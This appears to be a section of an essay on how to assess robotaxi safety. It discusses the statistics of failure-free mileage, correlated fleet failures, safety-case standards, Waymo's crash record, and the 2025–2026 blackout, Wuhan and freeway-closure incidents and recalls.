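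Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Their 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares this kind of estimate with others from Mobileye and Volvo, which also run to billions of miles. It criticizes all of them for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The table above uses the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts.

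Driverless Future, a blog, objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair, but it changes the result only slightly. On the blog's figures there were 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so the crash rate is about 8% lower than the death rate, and the failure-free distance rises from 294 to about 321 million miles.

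Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough. Any large fleet will have some injuries, but it will soon have enough of them to compare its rate with that of human drivers.

### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same for the whole distance, but developers retrain their policies and update the software, partly in response to failures found in testing. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every four weeks, each version drives 20 million miles. Completing that distance without a death shows, on its own, only that the version causes at most 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human rate.

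Most updates change little, so discarding everything learned from earlier versions would be excessive. But the old mileage cannot count in full, because a retrained neural network can behave differently in situations the developer did not mean to change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher agrees with Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that assuming the system stays the same is normally wrong. The researcher still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under this generous assumption is certainly too optimistic.

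The same researcher argues that miles driven should add to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing, since nobody would put a car on the road without some confidence in it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has half the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 2.4%. If they had started with even odds, that chance would still be 18%. Good earlier evidence greatly reduces the number of miles needed, but engineers would have to justify their initial 90% confidence.

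An update can also fail to correct the fault it was meant to fix. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

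### Thousands of copies of one driver

Cars that run the same policy also tend to make the same mistakes. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup truck being towed and hit it. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to Ferra.ru's *Самоуправляемые автомобили Waymo дважды столкнулись с одним и тем же грузовиком*. Nobody was hurt. Two human drivers could have made the same mistake, but the first driver's error would be little help in predicting the second's.

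Let each of $N$ cars fail on a given day with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two cars' failures. The variance of the number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

If failures are independent, $\rho=0$ and the bracket equals 1. With 3,871 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the bracket is almost 40, so the fleet provides about as much information about $p$ as 98 independent cars would. Correlated failures come in clusters, so a long period without any is weaker evidence of safety than the same mileage would be if failures were independent.

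Correlated failures also make it less likely that one car will make up for another's error. Suppose two cars at the crossing collide only if each fails to notice the other, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters. They crash once in a million encounters if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if both failures come from the same flaw and always occur together. Human drivers share some causes of error, such as fog and ice, but a faulty software update can give a whole fleet the same flaw overnight.

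Shared software has the advantage that one correction reaches every car. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had updated all the affected vehicles by the end of December 2024, months before it formally recalled 1,212 vehicles, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A city could not retrain all its human drivers in a few weeks. An operator can limit the risk of a bad update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first, though rare faults may not show up there.

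### Safety cases and the rules for using them

Driving enough miles to demonstrate safety would take too long, so engineers combine mileage with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

A safety case for BH-CBF could use the published proof to support the claim that cars never collide if the proof's assumptions hold. Each assumption would then be a separate claim that needs evidence. The developer would have to test brakes on wet and dry roads to show that the cars can stop as hard as the model predicts, and take radio measurements to show that messages arrive in time. The developer would also need an argument about what happens when a pedestrian appears, because the proof excludes pedestrians. The filter works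 with any policy, so the proof remains valid after retraining, which is an advantage over evidence from mileage.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, including the operating environment, machine learning, maintenance and safety monitoring after deployment. It does not require specific road tests or set a maximum crash rate, so its value depends on how honestly the developer looks for gaps in the safety case and how well independent assessors check it.

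ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to test an automated driving system through scenarios. Engineers identify reasonably foreseeable situations, such as another car cutting in, and work out which collisions the system should be able to prevent. The framework applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover crossings without traffic lights.

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicle types under United Nations regulations before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving systems. It combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting of what happens on the road.

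In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly intervene after deployment. Operators have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator and recall the vehicles, even if a software update has already fixed the fault. States decide whether driverless cars may operate, and California requires permits. In April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let it restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

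These standards and rules assess one manufacturer's system at a time. They cover how that system deals with other road users in general, and a developer could include encounters with other automated cars in a UL 4600 safety case. But neither they nor IEEE 2846 provide a common test of whether cars from two manufacturers can coordinate which goes first. Two manufacturers could therefore each have a convincing safety case even if their cars follow opposite conventions.

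### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest public record. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports from the company's figures that its cars had driven more than 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and about 53.5 million in San Francisco by the end of 2025. The table below compares Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix. Its last two columns multiply each rate by the distance driven.

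| Phoenix, to December 2025 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo incidents implied | Incidents expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.58 | 1.98 | about 40 | about 136 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.10 | about 1 | about 7 |

The result for injuries is strong. Based on 40 incidents, and treating the human benchmark as exact, the reduction is between 60% and 79% after allowing for random variation. The 90% reduction in serious injuries is less certain because it rests on a single incident. If about seven were expected, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate was at least 30% below the human benchmark. Neither result establishes the death rate, which would take far more driving to measure.

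Studies beyond Phoenix have found similar results. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found about 65% fewer crashes than for human drivers in the most recent full year.

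These figures do not all measure the same thing. Liability claims depend largely on who was at fault, while crash counts include cases in which someone hits a stationary robotaxi. Waymo took part in both detailed studies, which use data from before it offered freeway rides to the public. The company also chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them when conditions are too difficult, as it did in some cities when roads flooded. A fair comparison with human drivers has to cover the same kinds of road. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, which is right for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm overall, though a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

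Other biases work against Waymo. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes may be missing from official figures. Robotaxi operators report even slight contact. In 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

Raw crash counts can mislead. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Without the miles each company drove, this share reflects the size of Waymo's fleet more than its safety. In Los Angeles, Waymo's accidents tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

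Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. A TechCrunch investigation of workplace records, cited by Engadget, found that Waymo's and Zoox's test vehicles had injured dozens of test drivers, often by braking suddenly. Waymo's good results also do not carry over to its competitors. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to the same Engadget article.

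### What the fleets reveal about multi-agent learning

These records measure how a complete product performs, including its maps, sensors, driving software, remote staff and rules about where it may go, so none of them is a test of safe MARL. Waymo's researchers have published work that combines imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, but the crash data don't show how much either method contributes to driving on the road. The recall report Waymo filed in July 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) doesn't describe how the company trained the software or whether its cars exchange plans.

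Koopman has suggested that Waymo's cars began to have trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, after the company moved to "end-to-end" learning. An end-to-end system learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. This outside expert's explanation is plausible, but it concerns how a car interprets a scene, so it is not evidence about a cost budget, a shield or any other method of making several learning agents safe.

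Most of a robotaxi's encounters are with people. If one company's cars make up 1% of traffic and vehicles meet at random, about one encounter in 100 is with another of its cars. Fleet records therefore mainly show how a single automated car behaves among human drivers. They contain much less evidence about how the cars in a fleet deal with one another, and operators rarely report those encounters separately.

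Two robotaxis can collide without a failure of coordination between them. In November 2026, a crash in Phoenix involved two Waymo cars and injured three people, one critically. According to Waymo, as reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, a truck travelling at over 80 miles per hour hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into the other. If that is right, no coordination between the two cars would have prevented the crash.

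### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later (NDTV, 2025).

Waymo's explanation suggests that the problem was remote support. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for a human to confirm what their sensors detect. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently recognise them and often proceed. But the outage caused a surge in these requests, and the replies came too slowly.

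This can happen quickly. Waymo has not published the real figures, but suppose the support staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. Each request is a sensible precaution for the car that makes it, but together they overload the staff. In this respect the fleet resembled agents that share a limited resource without knowing how much the others will use.

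A shared trigger and a shared support centre are enough to explain why so many cars stopped, and there is no sign that they failed to negotiate with one another over who should go first. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests to the support centre, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the usual signals have failed. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued that larger fleets should face extra permit requirements for such emergencies. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a much harder test.

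### The stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

One evening at the end of March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China. Some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

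The police attributed the event to a "system malfunction" without explaining further. So many cars stopped in one evening that a common cause is much more likely than 100 separate perception errors, but the public account does not establish whether that cause was in the vehicles, a network or a central computer. Remote support struggled with the consequences, though this does not mean it caused the stop. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come by the time the passenger pressed the emergency button.

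Nothing in the police account indicates that the cars failed to coordinate. The passengers on the ring road were at risk from vehicles outside the fleet, a risk that BH-CBF omits by assuming that a stopped car is safe.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person on board. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

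The report gives two causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception error, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, which is a decision error. Better sensors would help only with the first. A recall over flooded roads earlier that spring also concerned a decision. On faster roads, a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

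Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detected a possible one. The company says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. But from 1 October its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times. Three of these entries were on 9 November, three days after the company had changed its operating area to reduce the risk, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

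On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". It cited three cars that entered a closed construction area near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco on 6 November, as The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country. On 19 November it filed a recall of about 4,500 vehicles over closed lanes, while still working on the remedy. Its cars were still off the freeways at the end of the month, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

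Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not raise its crash rate, although each put workers at risk. A regulator relying on crash rates would have learned of the problem only after somebody was hurt.

Remote support is a weaker safeguard at freeway speed. In the ten seconds a remote worker might need to understand a scene and respond, a car covers about 310 metres at 70 miles per hour, compared with 110 metres at 25 miles per hour. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge made the same point about delay in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). The June remedy had included more remote assistance for cars that entered a construction zone, but such help can arrive only after the car's first mistake. The published causes of the closed-lane incidents do not include slow remote support.

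The highway patrol incident is closer to a coordination failure, though with people rather than other automated cars. The officers were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. A second November recall concerned a related problem. A Waymo car followed the hand signals of an officer directing traffic at a junction, then lost sight of the officer and had a collision.

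A collision-avoidance filter would not have solved either problem. A car can keep a safe distance from every patrol vehicle and still defeat the purpose of the traffic break by passing them. The designer would have to add a rule that the police can temporarily close a lane, and the car would have to recognise when they are doing so.

California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. By the same statistics applied earlier to miles, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than one closure in 1,000. These would have to be largely different closures, because seven cars that pass the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways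 after construction zone incidents*, so it can collect some of these encounters at less risk to the public.
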